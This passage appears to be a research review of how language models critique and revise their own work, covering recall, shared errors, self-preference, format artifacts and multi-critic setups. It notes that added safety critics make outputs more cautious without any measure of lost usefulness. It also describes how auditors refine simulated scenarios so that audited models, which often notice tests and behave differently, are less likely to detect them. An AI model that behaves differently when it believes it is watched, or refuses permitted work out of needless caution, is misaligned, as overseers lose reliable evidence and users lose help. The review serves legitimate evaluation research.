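In the three tests on code, repeated critiques roughly doubled or tripled recall, but found at most about half of what independent critiques would have found. In the cardiology check, auditors examined only the questions that at least one run had flagged, so the total omits any hallucination that every run missed. The runs seem independent, but this omission makes them look more independent and more complete than they were.

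A model may miss some faults no matter how many critiques it generates. Dong examined 57 failing programs that none of three model families had flagged. Two AI raters judged that, for 44 of them, the task description did not specify the behaviour that the hidden tests required. In such cases the critic would have had to guess it.

False faults accumulate too. When GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed scientific code in another of Dong's experiments, a single reading flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones, while at least one of eight readings flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones. The extra seven readings added 11 points of recall and 16 points of false alarms, much as the illustration predicted. If the eight readings had been independent, at least one would have flagged 83% of the correct programs, so the model evidently repeated many of its false alarms.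 Some of those alarms may have been legitimate, because the benchmark contains mistakes.

Repetition adds little if the model hardly varies its answers. Dong also ran a stronger model, from the same vendor as the model that wrote the programs, at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. Over eight readings, its verdict changed on only 3 of the 110 failing programs.

Whether agreement between critiques indicates that they are correct varies by task. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) tested models that scan JavaScript code for security flaws, repeating each scan five times. Of the 158 findings that matched those of Snyk's own scanner, 85% appeared in all five runs. Half of the 161 unmatched findings appeared in only one. Keeping only findings that appeared in at least two runs would therefore remove half of the unmatched findings and lose few of the matched ones. But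 14% of the unmatched findings appeared in every run, so any false ones among them would pass even a rule requiring unanimity. Some unmatched findings may also be correct, since the scanner can miss real flaws.

In the cardiology runs, by contrast, the simplest version of the check caught 42 confirmed hallucinations, but 26 of them appeared in only one of three runs. Requiring a finding to appear in at least two runs would therefore discard most of the correct ones. *PROBE* falls in between. On average, only 57% of the findings from one run of GPT-5.6 Luna also appeared in another. Keeping only those that appeared in all ten runs raised the share matching maintainers' fixes from 7.0% to 10.5%.

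*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of an image-processing library with GPT-5 mini. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. Together they reported 243 distinct flaws, of which only 56 appeared in all ten scans. The second scan added 32 new findings on average, and the third added 18. The paper warns that repeated scans do not necessarily find proportionally more of the true vulnerabilities.

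### Overlap and shared errors between models

*PROBE* suggests that a bug that is hard for one model to find is usually hard for others too, rather than missed by chance or because of one model's particular training. Another model found a bug only 5% of the time when none of nine runs of GPT-5.6 Luna found it, but 87% of the time when all nine did. If the models had found bugs at random within each type, the rate would have been between 12% and 17%.

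Kim and colleagues found that different models make many of the same criticisms of a paper. They paired every point in one review with every point in another and counted a match when both made the same criticism of the same thing. About 21% of pairs matched between two AI reviewers, compared with 3% between two humans. These percentages depend on the length of the reviews, because even two identical reviews of five points would match on only 5 of 25 pairs, or 20%. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 points and the human ones 8.8, so there were roughly 0.9 matches per AI point and 0.3 per human point. The AI reviewers probably repeated each other about three times as much as the humans did, and a second AI reviewer added little. Each model was limited to five points, which may have increased the overlap by leading it to report only the most obvious problems.

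Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured the same tendency in reviews that conferences and journals received. GPT-6 Luna listed the separate problems in each review, and another model call grouped the ones that described the same problem in the same part of the paper. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises six problems, another raises ten and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or 33%. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, average overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 reviews to 21.3% in the 2027 reviews. On average, a third review of a paper added 5.46 problems that the first two had not raised, down from 6.12.

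Reviews that a detector flagged as written or edited by a language model overlapped more than other reviews of the same paper, by 3.0 percentage points in 2024–2025 and 4.5 in 2026–2027. This could be because reviews in the same style are easier to match, so Gusev had GPT-6 Luna alter human reviews written before 2023 while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 percentage points and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9, so wording explains less than a third of even the smaller gap. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and the detector may have missed some use of language models. The reviewers also differed in their prompts and models, so the figures are only indirect evidence about one model criticising the same draft repeatedly.

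Part of the overlap comes from points that would fit any draft. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found the phrase "how does the method handle" in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, whereas the most common phrase in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. When several critiques contain the same stock question, their agreement is poor evidence of a fault.

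Some evidence also suggests that different models find different faults. When three models reviewed the same code in *AACR-Bench* (2026), only 11 of the valid comments came from all three, and many came from just one. In Dong's study, pooling caught more failing programs but also flagged more correct ones. Eight readings from one model flagged 30% of the failing programs and 16% of the correct ones, while twenty readings from three model families flagged 48% and 36%.

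On questions with fixed answers, models often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. More accurate models may therefore miss fewer faults without becoming more useful as second opinions.

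### Self-preference

A model that overrates its own text may leave out real faults when it criticises that text. Experiments in which models judge answers offer some evidence that they overrate their own. A judge that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each model's ranking of its own medical answer with other models' rankings of it. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names would not remove it.

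*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the bias even when judges checked answers against specific criteria. It grew with answer length on a medical and a programming benchmark. One proposed explanation is that models favour text they find easy to predict. When the paper compared only highly predictable answers, a clear preference remained on programming and a very slight one on medicine. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety in language models, found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own family.

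Dong's experiment on scientific code comes closer to self-critique. Claude Haiku 4.5 read its own programs eight times and flagged about 26% of the faulty ones and 18% of the correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 73% of the same faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones. The gap between the models may have little to do with self-preference, since they also differ in ability and in how randomly they sampled their answers.

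### Critique quality and the revision

False faults can pass directly into the revision. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a statistical model of radon levels in houses. In the artificial data, radon depended on the floor of the house and the amount of uranium, while two other variables, county and soil type, were irrelevant. The draft model used only uranium, so its one real fault was the missing floor variable. An ordinary language-model critic wrote twenty critiques, and another language model revised the draft in response to each. The revisions often added every available variable, including the irrelevant ones. Checking for agreement between critiques would probably not have helped, because so many led to the same unnecessary additions.

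Li and colleagues' own system had GPT-4 Turbo express each suspected fault as a short program that calculates a statistic from the data. The system then calculated the same statistic on data simulated from the draft model, and kept the criticism only if the real value would be very unusual under that model, after allowing for the number of tests. Five of twenty critiques passed. Four correctly identified the missing floor variable and mostly led to targeted revisions. The fifth was correct that the draft did not reproduce the range of radon levels, so it was precise by the usual definition. But it did not explain why the draft failed, and the reviser produced a poor revision by adding variables indiscriminately.

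Precision and recall therefore do not show how much a critique will help. Sun and colleagues found that critiques with better scores could lead to better revisions, but Dong found a large change in critiques with no clear effect on the result. One added sentence telling the critic to look for what the visible tests did not cover increased the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. After one revision, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose by 5.4 points (95% interval −0.9 to 12.1). Some of the new flags may have named the wrong cause, and others may have described faults that the reviser could not repair.

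## Experiments with one self-critique at a time

If a single self-critique leads a model to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones, further critiques from the same prompt may well do the same. Experiments with single critiques have produced conflicting results, and much of the conflict comes from how researchers worded the request, which tasks they chose and how they extracted the final answers.

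### The answer key

By 2023, several groups had reported that models reasoned better after reviewing their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that some of these experiments used the known correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The model therefore revised only wrong answers and could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

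Huang and colleagues had a model answer a question, review its answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. They ran this loop with and without the answer key. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | First answer | With the key | Without the key, two rounds |
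|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The gains with the answer key may not reflect any skill at criticism. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so someone who knows only that an answer is wrong and guesses at random from the remaining options will, on average, fix half of the wrong answers in two tries. Guessing this way would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

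Without the answer key, every model lost accuracy on every task after two rounds. The largest drop was GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look somewhat relevant, so asking the model to reconsider can push it towards one of them. Llama-2 70B fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on school mathematics. The GPT-4 losses are less certain because they come from only 200 questions per task, and 100 for HotpotQA.

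### Neutral prompts and low temperature

The prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, objected that this wording implies there are problems to find. In their example, GPT-3.5 is asked where one can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chooses "field". When told to find problems, it remarks that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". When asked instead to verify whether the response gives the most appropriate answer, it keeps "field".

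They compared three wordings of the self-critique request on six benchmarks at temperature 0. Asking the model to find problems lowered GPT-4's average from 89.1% to 80.5% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 73.8% to 62.1%. Asking whether the answer was correct or incorrect lowered each of these averages by about two points. Neutrally asking the model to verify the answer raised the averages of all four models, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 points, and it took three model calls instead of one.

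Earlier experiments had also suggested that milder critique prompts do less harm. GPT-4 Turbo lost 3.5 points on school mathematics after one round when Huang and colleagues asked it to report any serious problems, but only 0.5 points, or one question in 200, when they asked it to verify the answer and explain. The milder prompt did not always prevent a large loss, since Llama-2 fell from 64% to 24% on CommonSenseQA with the same request to verify.

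Raising the temperature made GPT-3.5's revisions worse but hardly affected GPT-4's. Liu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 gave its reasons before its verdict, while GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict first and justify it afterwards, so a random slip in the verdict carried through to the final answer. Anyone who wants many different critiques from the same prompt has to accept the randomness that hurt GPT-3.5.

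### Self-Refine and the wording of the first prompt

*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 20% across tasks for Self-Refine, with only modest improvements on mathematical reasoning. The scoring may explain part of this difference. A revised solution to a mathematics problem has to reach the right number, whereas a judge comparing two pieces of prose can prefer a revision just because it is fuller.

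Another part of the reported gain comes from the prompts. One of Self-Refine's largest gains was on the task of fitting given concepts into sentences, where its self-correction loop raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 using seven calls. Huang and colleagues observed that the feedback prompt gave more information about the task than the drafting prompt did. The critiques were therefore supplying instructions that the drafting prompt should have included. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the drafting prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and running the original loop on that draft lowered the score to 75.1.

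A good critique can still help on open-ended tasks. In *CRITIQUELLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) trained a separate critic on GPT-4's assessments, and its critiques improved ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT could therefore use criticism, at least from a specialised model.

### Results by task in 2026

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, give a more favourable picture. They tested five models at temperature 0, and on every benchmark the revised answers beat the first ones when they pooled the models. SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. BBEH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions, of which they used the multiple-choice ones. The published percentages give these repair and regression rates:

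| Model and task | Drafts right | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 76% | 74% | 0% | +18.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97% | 100% | 0% | +3.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open answers | 81% | 9% | 0.5% | +1.4 points |
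| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 points |

The large gains on SAT are weak evidence about written critiques, because the model revisited and revised its answer in response to a single prompt. The models wrote an explicit critique only on BBEH and HLE, where the gains were much smaller.

Haiku's accuracy on HLE rose from 11.0% to 13.5% even though revision spoiled 77% of its right answers, because it had so few right answers to begin with. Random guessing on a five-option question scores 20%, so the gain may mean only that Haiku replaced one set of guesses with another. If Haiku spoiled right answers and fixed wrong ones at the same rates on easier questions, revision would lower its accuracy substantially.

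Stav and colleagues attribute the differences to how easily a model can check its answer. Two judge models rated the BBEH tasks on this, and their ratings correlated at 0.65 with the average gain from revision. On tasks rated low on both ease of checking and the amount of reasoning required, such as recommending a film, revision either didn't improve results or made them worse. In the word game Codenames, where many clues are acceptable, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

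However, revision can also make answers worse when they are easy to check. Wan and colleagues ran one round of Self-Refine on five tasks, including the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24 and can check a solution with simple arithmetic. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on this game fell from 84.7% to 52.0%. The percentages fit a set of 98 puzzles, in which it corrected 5 wrong answers and changed 37 correct answers to wrong ones. Averaged over the five tasks, R1 fell from 69% to 61% and o3-mini from 73% to 70%, so training to reason at length did not prevent these losses. GPT-4o gained two points. Because o3-mini had gained accuracy in Liu and Meng's tests, neither result shows how self-critique affects it in general.

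### Revising without a critique

A revision gives the model another attempt at the problem as well as a critique to read, so researchers have to compare revisions made with and without a critique to find out what it contributes. Bilal and colleagues did this with their system of eight solutions and four rounds. In one version the reviser read the critique, and in the other it saw only the previous reasoning.

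| Model, on MATH500 | Vote over eight unrevised solutions | Revised without critique | Revised with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

For the smaller model, rewriting accounted for 26.2 of the 28.6 points gained, and the critiques accounted for the other 2.4. The critiques also helped on most of the other tests, but those tests are small, and a rise from 27.5% to 32.5% on one competition set amounts to two problems. The version with critiques also made more model calls than the version without them.

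Voting over the revised solutions continued to gain correct answers across the four rounds, with few regressions, even though the corrections broke more individual answers than they fixed for some models and rounds.

Bilal and colleagues print one solution in full, for a geometry problem whose answer is 28 degrees. The model has the right answer after the first round. In the second, the critic objects to the reasoning and proposes the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle −34 degrees. The reviser ignores the equation, writes a new argument and gets 28 again. Bilal and colleagues present this as a successful critique, but the critic gave the reviser only a reason to start over and a wrong equation, which happened to do no harm.

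Wan and colleagues go further and drop the critique. In their method, Self-Thought, the model restates the problem as a set of variables, constraints and a general type, then solves it again using that description and its old answer. The average over the five tasks rose for all four models, from 30% to 54% for GPT-4o-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. Because Self-Thought is their own method, they may have put more work into its prompts than into those of the methods they compared it with. Still, the models that lost accuracy under Self-Refine improved their answers when they weren't asked for a critique.

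### Format repair that looks like self-correction

Most of these experiments score answers with a program that searches the model's text for a final answer. If the model runs out of space before it gets there, the program counts the answer as wrong. A revision that merely states the answer properly then looks like a repair. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated the two by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

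change in accuracy = change among answers readable both times + right answers gained from unreadable drafts − right answers lost to unreadable revisions

With Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, revision appeared to add 14.5 points. However, the scoring program had been unable to read 20% of the drafts. Among answers it could read both before and after revision, the gain was 0.8 points, and only this gain can show that the model replaced wrong answers with right ones.

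An unreadable draft might also have contained a wrong answer that the revision corrected. To test this, Chen and colleagues kept the model's existing reasoning from before and after revision and forced the model to end each text with one of the permitted letters. The apparent gain on MMLU fell from 14.5 to 5.3 points. Across the eight comparisons with the most unreadable answers, forcing a letter closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent gain and the gain among readable answers. The remaining gap may include some real improvement.

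The same fault can make revision look harmful. Qwen3.5-4B appeared to lose 6.8 points on school mathematics under prompts that often led it to run out of space while revising. After Chen and colleagues fixed the prompts, it gained 1.0 point. They also took drafts from this task that had ended without a readable answer and made the model continue from the words "Therefore, my final answer is". This recovered the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% for two rounds of review.

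Apart from changes in format, models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed their answers. The exception was on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, where revision brought a real gain of a few points at most. The two smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed their answers much more often, and in five of six tests the changes lowered their scores by 2.3 to 5.3 points. In five tests of two much larger models, Hy3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, apparent gains reached 27.5 points, but there was no net change among readable answers. Four of those five tests had too many unreadable answers to meet the paper's standard, so they are more useful as a warning about scoring than as a measurement of large models.

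This gives reason to recheck some of the other results. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-14B scored 74.5% on school mathematics before revision, well below the 85.2% scored by the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Even the harmful request to find problems then raised the larger model's score to 86.2%. Because it started so far behind and recovered under any prompt, it probably had a formatting problem. In the experiments by Wan and colleagues, o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 fell from 87% to exactly 0% when it revised with a checklist, and it is unlikely that the model had lost the ability to solve every puzzle.

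### How often right answers flip

In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) measured the regression rate, which they call false flips, on cause-and-effect questions whose obvious answer is wrong. GPT-5.2 answered 96.3% of them correctly at first. When asked "Are you sure?", it abandoned 20% of its right answers and corrected 24.5% of its wrong ones. At that starting accuracy, the false flips would lower accuracy by about 19 percentage points, while the corrections would raise it by less than one.

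The rate varies widely between runs and prompts. In another of their tests, "Are you sure?" flipped 4 of 49 right answers (8%), while a critique of the reasoning flipped none of 49. With groups this small, a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

In a larger and more convincing comparison, 10% to 31% of right answers flipped when the feedback included a statement that the model had been incorrect. When the feedback criticised the reasoning without that statement, none flipped in about 300 tests, so the true rate is unlikely to be above 1%. The critiques came from a separate judge model or from the benchmark's own explanations, so these figures measure how GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 respond to criticism, not how good their own critiques are.

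### Three explanations and the tests that separate them

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why self-critique fails: the critic has the same blind spots as the author, asking for criticism implies that something is wrong, and the remaining errors are too deep to find by rereading.

The evidence is strongest for the effect of the request, because several experiments changed its wording and kept the model and questions the same. The wording accounts for much of the accuracy lost in the early studies, but it explains only why models change right answers to wrong ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the suggestion of a fault, the gain was only about one point, so something else must prevent models from correcting their wrong answers.

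*Self-Correction Bench* tests for blind spots by changing only who appears to have made an error. The same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. The measure of the blind spot is:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A blind spot of 0 means authorship makes no difference, and 1 means the model corrects only other people's errors. The average of 64.5% came from open models without reasoning training, but Claude Sonnet 4 also had a blind spot of 41.4%. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the blind spot, because the model can correct the same error when it is presented as someone else's.

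Those errors were planted, however. Tsui, who built the benchmark, also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, possibly because they didn't know enough to correct the rest. Presenting a draft as someone else's work takes little effort and may be worth trying, but it would apparently leave most of these natural errors in place.

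Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets he examined, the typical example contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that such remedies do not explain why writing a word should make a model less able to detect that the word is wrong.

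The idea of deep errors comes from *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, which reports that weaker models repaired a larger share of their errors and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. In a single attempt, GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of 168 wrong answers (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku 43 of 148 (29%), while the more accurate DeepSeek repaired 5 of 30 (17%). Because DeepSeek made only 30 errors, its true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, so the paradox may not exist. The division into shallow and deep errors is also uncertain, because the models classified their own mistakes. Stav and colleagues found mixed results. Their most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, repaired the smallest share of its errors on the open BBEH questions but all of its few errors on SAT.

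The same experiments show that a model can repair an error without detecting it. Asked whether its wrong solutions were correct, Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% as wrong, yet it repaired 29% when told to check and correct them. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and repaired 27%. The test included no right solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100% for recognition. Haiku presumably solved the problems again and sometimes got a different answer. When the models first had to point out the faulty step, GPT-3.5's repair rate fell to 15% and Haiku's to 13%. A critique that points to the wrong place may be worse than none, because it keeps the new attempt close to the old reasoning.

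A model that detects a conflict in its reasoning may fail to generate a better answer, or it may generate one and not adopt it. *AhaPro* (2026) describes a way to test which happens, using picture puzzles. The experiment starts from the point of conflict and varies whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning and whether an independent search supplies other candidates. If the earlier reasoning is the obstacle, removing it should help even without new candidates. If the model cannot generate a better answer, it will need candidates from the search.

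## Experiments that change the number of critiques

Few experiments vary the number of self-generated critiques, and most of those also change something else, such as the drafting prompt or the number of revisions. Some measure only whether the critic judges the draft correctly, not whether the revision is better.

### Several critics reading the same draft

In *LLM Review* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, write science-fiction stories of about 300 words and criticise each other's drafts. Each copy has a persona, such as a futuristic or an ecological writer. It reads the other copies' first drafts, comments on qualities such as originality and character, and revises its own story using the comments it received. It never sees the others' revisions, which is meant to keep the stories from becoming alike. With three writers, each story receives two critiques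 in each of three rounds. GPT-4o then scores the stories from 0 to 5 on five aspects.

Li and colleagues varied the number of writers and found that three did best. Stories from three writers averaged 4.00 across the five aspects, compared with 3.54 for stories that the model wrote in one attempt. As Li and colleagues added more writers, all five scores fell. They suggest that this was "likely due to feedback dilution", but they did not test that explanation.

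Other explanations are possible, because adding a writer does more than add one critique per story. Every writer also has one more story to review, so the total number of reviews per round rises from 6 with three writers to 20 with five. The prompts grow longer, and the new persona may give worse advice than the first three. The story also has little room, so if one critic wants a richer setting and another wants deeper characters, the writer has to fit both changes into the same few sentences. An experiment testing whether the amount of feedback alone does harm would have to give the reviser many comments known to be correct.

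The evidence for the decline also comes only from GPT-4o's scores. Nine students rated stories too, and their scores agreed moderately well with GPT-4o's, but they saw only stories from the standard set-up with three writers. It is also unclear how much of the gain from three writers came from criticism. The process costs about nine times as much as writing one story, and Li and colleagues did not compare it with writing nine stories and keeping the best. Scores varied far more for single-attempt stories (a standard deviation of about 1.1) than for stories from three writers (0.2 to 0.3), so part of the gain may have come from avoiding a few very bad stories.

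Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, found that safety results kept improving as they added critics. In their experiment, Qwen3-8B responds to harmful requests from the SafeEdit benchmark. The same model also acts as each critic, using a short prompt that assigns it a social role, such as mother or school principal. Each critic accepts the answer or rejects it with a comment, and the model rewrites the answer until every critic accepts it or it reaches the round limit. A separate classifier judges whether the final answer is safe.

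With one role, 83.7% of the answers were safe. Two roles raised this to 85.8% and five to 86.6%, each averaged over ten combinations of roles. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 200 requests, so the second role made about four more answers safe, and the next three together made fewer than two more safe.

The roles also appear in the prompt for the first draft, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from the critics. Without any critics, the mother and principal roles together gave 79.5% safe answers, compared with 78.5% for each role alone. So up to half of the gain from adding the second role may have come from a safer first draft.

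This test should produce a curve that never falls, because it does not penalise false faults. If a critic objects to a harmless sentence and the model removes it, the answer is still safe. Any one critic can also force a revision, so each new critic makes the system more cautious. Zhou and colleagues measured only safety, not whether the answers became less useful. In the fault-counting illustration, removing the penalty for false faults leaves a gain of 3.6 × (1 − 0.6^n), which rises quickly and then levels off. The measured curve levels off even sooner, perhaps because critics that share a model find many of the same problems.

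### Better verdicts without better revisions

Sampling many critiques can make a model better at judging whether a draft is right. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained two 14-billion-parameter models to criticise solutions to mathematics problems. Each critic started from the same model that wrote the solutions, but its extra training makes this a favourable case of self-critique. They collected 16 solutions to each problem from two competition sets, then sampled 64 critiques and pooled them to judge the solutions. On AIME25, a set of problems from a 2025 American competition, performance rose steadily with the number of critiques, by up to 4%. On the other set, OlympiadBench, performance changed less as critiques were added.

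They did not test whether 64 critiques led to a better revision. The reviser received only one critique, and only when the critic judged the solution wrong. Their preliminary experiment on AIME25 suggests that better verdicts would not have been enough to improve the revisions. In the table, "trained critic" means a critic after its first stage of training, which used examples written by a larger model.

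| Model and critic | Correct verdicts | Right answers before revision | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 51.8% | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained critic | 80.6% | 14.4% | 15.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, untrained | 71.5% | 49.2% | 52.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, trained critic | 78.9% | 49.2% | 51.4% |

Training made Qwen's verdicts 29 points more accurate, but the revised answers improved by only half a point. With the other model, the critic with the better verdicts led to slightly worse revisions. Tang and colleagues found that the trained critics often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and that their comments located errors without explaining how to correct them.

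Verdicts from multiple critiques are easy to combine. If 40 of 64 critiques call a solution wrong, the system can go with the majority, and some of the random errors cancel out. But those 40 critiques may blame different steps and suggest different corrections, and the reviser cannot determine from the count which to follow.

The quality of a single critique made a larger difference to the revision. Tang and colleagues next trained the Qwen critic by reinforcement learning. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, revision raised accuracy to 18.5%, and further training of the same kind brought it to 19.6%. When they used the further training to also reward the critic for correct revisions, accuracy reached 21.2%. All of these results used one critique per solution.

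Critiques can even make verdicts worse. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored two captions of the same video, a draft and a version that people had helped to correct. Averaged over five kinds of caption, it gave the corrected version the higher score 89.8% of the time when it scored the captions directly, but only 82.7% of the time when it wrote a critique and read it before scoring. Averaging the scores from five critiques raised this to 86.0%, which was still lower than with no critique.

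Asking for the critique after the score did not cause this harm. The model succeeded 90.6% of the time with one attempt and 91.6% when it averaged five. A critique written after the score cannot influence it, so reading bad critiques probably caused the losses when the critique came first.

### Sixteen critiques or sixteen new drafts

Cen and colleagues also compared several ways to use computation on the captions themselves. The fine-tuned model can write a caption, criticise it, revise it and score the result. It learned to do this from videos for which trained experts had criticised a draft caption and approved the corrected version, so it was far better prepared to critique its own work than an ordinary model.

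The results are BLEU-4 scores, which compare a caption with a human-approved reference by counting the sequences of one to four words that the two share. An accurate, detailed caption can be worded in many ways, so the scores are low in absolute terms. The best fine-tuned model scored 18.2 with a single caption and no revision. The compute figures below count each caption, critique or revision as one generation and leave out the scoring step, which takes much less compute.

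| Method | Generations | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Write one caption and 16 critiques, choose the best critique, revise once | 18 | 20.1 |
| Write one caption, revise once per critique, choose the best revision | 33 with 16 critiques | 21.0–21.4 |
| Write 16 captions, choose the best | 16 | 25.1 |

Revising once per critique did slightly better than choosing one critique in advance. One likely reason is that the scores then reflect what each critique did to the caption, as in the repair tree for programs. But it took nearly twice as many generations to gain about one point of BLEU-4. Writing 16 new captions took the fewest generations and improved on a single caption by more than twice as much as either critique method.

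This result is less surprising because revisions tend to vary less than new captions. All 16 revisions start from the same draft, so they tend to keep whatever the critiques do not mention, including undetected errors. New captions can differ in every detail, which gives the scorer more to choose from. If caption quality follows a normal distribution and the scorer always picks the best, the best of 16 new captions will be about 1.77 standard deviations above their average. If the revisions vary only half as much, their average must be about 0.9 of those standard deviations higher for the best revision to match the best new caption.

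The model's training may also have made its revisions worse. It learned to revise using only critiques written by people, which were nearly always correct, so it may have learned to follow any critique it received. At test time, it revised using its own critiques instead.

BLEU-4 is an imperfect measure of accuracy because a caption can share most of its wording with the reference and still confuse left with right. But Cen and colleagues found that it ranked pairs of captions in the same order as human raters 95% of the time, though some pairs included deliberately false captions, which are easy to rank. The captioning result is consistent with Saunders and colleagues' doubts about whether critiques are worth their computation.

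### Repeated rounds of critique and revision

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of repeated revision, using self-critique to produce training data for a harmless model. The model answered a harmful request, then criticised and revised its answer four times in a row, each time using a written principle chosen at random from 16. Models trained on human preferences scored the answers as more harmless but less helpful after each revision. The first revision removed most of the harmful content.

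Using more principles made little difference to harmlessness, but it led to more varied revisions. The largest models produced revisions that were nearly as harmless when they skipped the critique. Those models are now very old, but much newer ones have also improved the criticised quality at the expense of another.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, used self-critique to make safety audits more realistic. In such an audit, one model (the auditor) places another in a simulated situation to see whether it will misbehave. The auditor follows a short instruction that sets out what to test, plays the user and invents the results of the other model's actions. Models often notice that the situation is artificial, and may then behave differently. To prevent this, the auditor refines each of its moves as follows:

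1. The auditor drafts its next move.
2. A copy of the audited model criticises the draft, explaining how to make the conversation look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the move.
4. Another copy of the audited model compares the new version with the best one so far, and keeps whichever looks more like real use.
5. The process repeats from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In the most detailed test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor, the critic and the audited model, so the critiques were self-generated. To measure realism, another copy of Sonnet 4.6 compared a complete audit with a real conversation and chose the one that seemed more realistic. It chose the audit 9% of the time without critiques and 34% of the time with 16 rounds of critique per move, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. An audit can have 30 moves, so 16 rounds per move may mean 480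 critiques in one audit.

Over the same range, a score for how closely the audit followed its original instruction fell steadily from 0.89 to 0.79. Two other models gave this score from 1 to 10, and Ahlqvist and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, so the drop was about 0.9 points on the original scale. A related version of the method, with Claude Opus 4.7 in every role, reduced the score from 0.82 to 0.55.

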